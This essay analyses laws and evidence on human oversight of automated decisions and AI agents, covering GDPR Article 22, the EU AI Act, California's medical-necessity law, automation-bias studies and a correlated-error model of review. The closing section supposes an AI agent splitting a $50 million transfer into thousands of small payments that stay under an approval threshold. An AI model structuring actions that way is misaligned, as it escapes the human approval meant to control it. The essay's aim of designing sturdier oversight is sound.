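California no longer requires a human driver in Waymo's cars, but it keeps strong control over the company through a permit that it can withdraw in whole or in part. The state suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. A permit like this may improve safety more than a compulsory driver would, but it doesn't satisfy people who think a human should be in charge whatever the crash rate.

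### Rules that reserve decisions

Crew rules for pilots and conductors keep a person in a vehicle. A few newer laws try to protect a person's role in a decision instead, which is closer to what an autonomy cap for AI agents would do.

The oldest of these is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents or another law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can contest the result and demand that a human step in. So in practice, Article 22 often provides human review only after the decision, and only for people who ask.

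A firm could avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the program decides. European courts have partly closed this loophole. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily when they refused a loan. Earlier that year, an appeals court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. In both cases, a court examined what the human actually did only after someone sued.

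Legislators can also weaken such a right. The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in 2025 its Parliament let firms automate significant decisions in many more cases, as long as people can contest the decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Developers must build them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, disregard their output and stop them. For most systems, the article requires human supervision but doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is an exception. In most uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

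Firms have not yet had to comply. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it. The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission had asked for more time because the technical standards were not ready, and industry had also lobbied for a delay. The postponement is a mild warning about such rules, because it pushed back the requirement for human oversight by at least 16 months before any firm had to bear its cost.

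California went further for decisions about medical necessity. Under a law that Newsom signed in September 2024, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or reduce care as not medically necessary. AI may help but may not make that decision, and the reviewer must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

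Unlike the rules for pilots and trains, this law makes no exception for a machine shown to be as good as the clinician. It is therefore an autonomy cap in the full sense, and it binds firms that would save money without it. It requires a human only for refusals of care, where the patient would bear the loss. An insurer can let software approve care alone and is left to protect its own money in those cases.

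The law sets no minimum time for a review. A doctor who denied claims in bulk without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, would break it, but one who opened each file for ten seconds might be hard to catch. State regulators can inspect the AI tools and audit how insurers use them. The law does not cover health plans at the many large employers that pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law keeps states from regulating those plans. After less than two years, the state law is good evidence that a legislature will adopt such a cap, but much weaker evidence that the cap changes what happens to patients.

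### Whether required reviewers catch errors

Critics of these laws expect the required human to simply approve whatever the system decides. Experiments with well-trained people lend considerable support to this view. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms while looking at suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

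| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

These doctors looked at the original image rather than a summary. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. A law like California's, which requires a license and access to the evidence, would not have prevented these mistakes.

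Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model from software engineering that helps explain why a second check can do so little. Let *b* be the chance that the machine makes an error in a given case, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all cases, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

**average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t**

The covariance is positive when the machine and the checker tend to fail on the same cases. People who only multiply the two averages assume that it is zero.

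Suppose, using invented figures, that a fifth of an insurer's claims are hard. Its agent errs on 10 percent of the hard claims and none of the easy ones, or 2 percent overall. A reviewer would miss 90 percent of errors in hard claims and 40 percent in easy ones, or half on average. Multiplying these averages gives an uncaught error in 1 percent of all claims. The true figure is 1.8 percent, because all the agent's errors are in the claims where the reviewer is weakest. In a test with errors planted at random, the reviewer would catch half of them, but would catch only a tenth of the errors the agent actually makes. In the earlier insurance example, a drop of that size left the review worth no more than its cost.

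Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's decision before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it, as seems to have happened to the radiologists. The remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment first. But that requires the reviewer to do the whole job, and a firm that automated the job to save labor will not want to pay for that.

A human reviewer can also make a good system's decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and to worsen results where the AI was better. As agents improve, they will outperform people on more of the decisions covered by a fixed rule.

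Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. Green worries more that the requirement makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency that can point to a human overseer has less reason to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all.

This evidence is strong against having a person approve or reject a machine's answers many times a day. It is weaker against requiring a second pilot, who sees the sky and instruments directly instead of relying on the first pilot's report, and who can act at once. Pilots and conductors also ride in the vehicle, so an error they miss may kill them. They have more at stake than a claims reviewer would under any penalty a court could impose.

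Regulators could create some of these conditions in an office. They could limit the number of cases per reviewer, require reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the machine's, and plant realistic errors to measure how many reviewers find. These measures would raise the cost of review, which would give the firm more reason to want the rule removed.

Lawmakers could also stop requiring that the checker be human. Ghanem says that a different kind of model, a conventional program that tests code, or a mathematical proof can provide an independent check for the faults it covers. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check caught far more than people did. Ghanem reserves for humans authority over what the system is supposed to do, accountability for the result, and the power to halt it as a last resort. If lawmakers want humans involved for those reasons but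 justify the rule only by the errors people catch, a firm can easily attack it once the machine catches more.

### Why some rules last, and how AI agents compare

The crew rules are simple to check because an inspector can count the pilots on a flight or the crew on a train. AI agents have no such fixed crew positions, so one engineer may be responsible for three agents in the morning and three hundred in the afternoon, and "a human oversees the system" is true in both cases. A rule could fix a ratio of agents to people, but a firm can merge ten agents into one that does the same work, which would improve the ratio without any change in oversight.

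A second pilot also doesn't slow the plane down, and the wages are spread over everyone on board. If the pilot costs $200 an hour (an invented figure) and the plane carries 160 people, each passenger pays $1.25 an hour. One conductor can likewise serve a train almost three miles long. Reviewing an agent's work has neither advantage, because twice as many code changes take about twice as much reading, and each change waits until someone has read it. A rule that reserved these decisions for people would become more expensive every time the agents became faster.

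A pilot has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe order because a regulator can take away the pilot's license. The license requirement also prevents a company from hiring whoever is cheapest. Most people who check AI agents hold no license for that work. California's law addresses this by relying on a profession that was already licensed. Legislators could do the same for some decisions in law, medicine, accounting and structural engineering, but customer service and most software work have no licensed profession to rely on.

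Members of those professions will also fight for the rule. A rail union took the government to court over the 2019 withdrawal and joined the 2026 case to defend the new rule. A doctors' association sponsored California's bill. Claims reviewers and junior programmers are seldom organized, and a firm that hires contractors to approve an agent's actions can end their contracts before they organize. Still, the Teamsters' defeats in California show that organizing is not enough once officials believe the machine is safe.

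The one advantage agents may have is that human oversight of them is easier to inspect. Nobody records how attentively a conductor watches the track, but a firm can log every action an agent takes, who approved it and how many seconds that person spent on it. Regulators with access to those logs could notice within days that people were starting to approve actions without reviewing them. Firms currently decide what to log and who may read the logs, so the law would have to specify both.

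The crew rules also benefit from putting the burden of proof on the company. EASA and the FRA ask it to show that removing a person is at least as safe, and if the evidence is unclear, the person stays. In 2019 the FRA instead asked for proof that one-person crews were more dangerous, and it reached the opposite result from nearly the same data. A firm can usually put an AI agent to work without asking permission. By the time a regulator considers requiring a human, the firm has redesigned the job and dismissed the people who knew how to do it, and the regulator has to prove that bringing them back is worthwhile.

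A rule that binds every firm in an industry can still leave that industry exposed to outside competitors. The railroads gave the FRA a study on how automation could give trucking a labor-cost advantage. If trucks lose their drivers while trains must keep two people, some freight will move to the road, and the rule will protect conductors on fewer trains. Software is easier to move than freight. An insurer that operates in California has to follow the state's rules, but a company that sells code can have it written and approved wherever the rules are loosest.

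The crew model best fits decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse. Ghanem proposes choosing them by their consequences, reversibility and urgency, and by whether a machine can verify the result and whether an attacker might interfere. Deleting a company's live database or sending $50 million to a new account would qualify. A law could require a named employee to approve each of these decisions, and since they are rare, the firm would lose little by waiting for approval.

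Such a law would need a threshold, and an AI agent, unlike a train, could stay under it by splitting a large action into smaller ones. It could send the $50 million as 5,000 payments of $10,000, perhaps without anyone intending to evade the rule, because small payments go through faster. Banks already face this problem with customers who split cash deposits to avoid reporting limits, which is a crime under American law. A cap on AI agents would have to count related actions together as one decision, and someone other than the agent would have to judge which actions are related.
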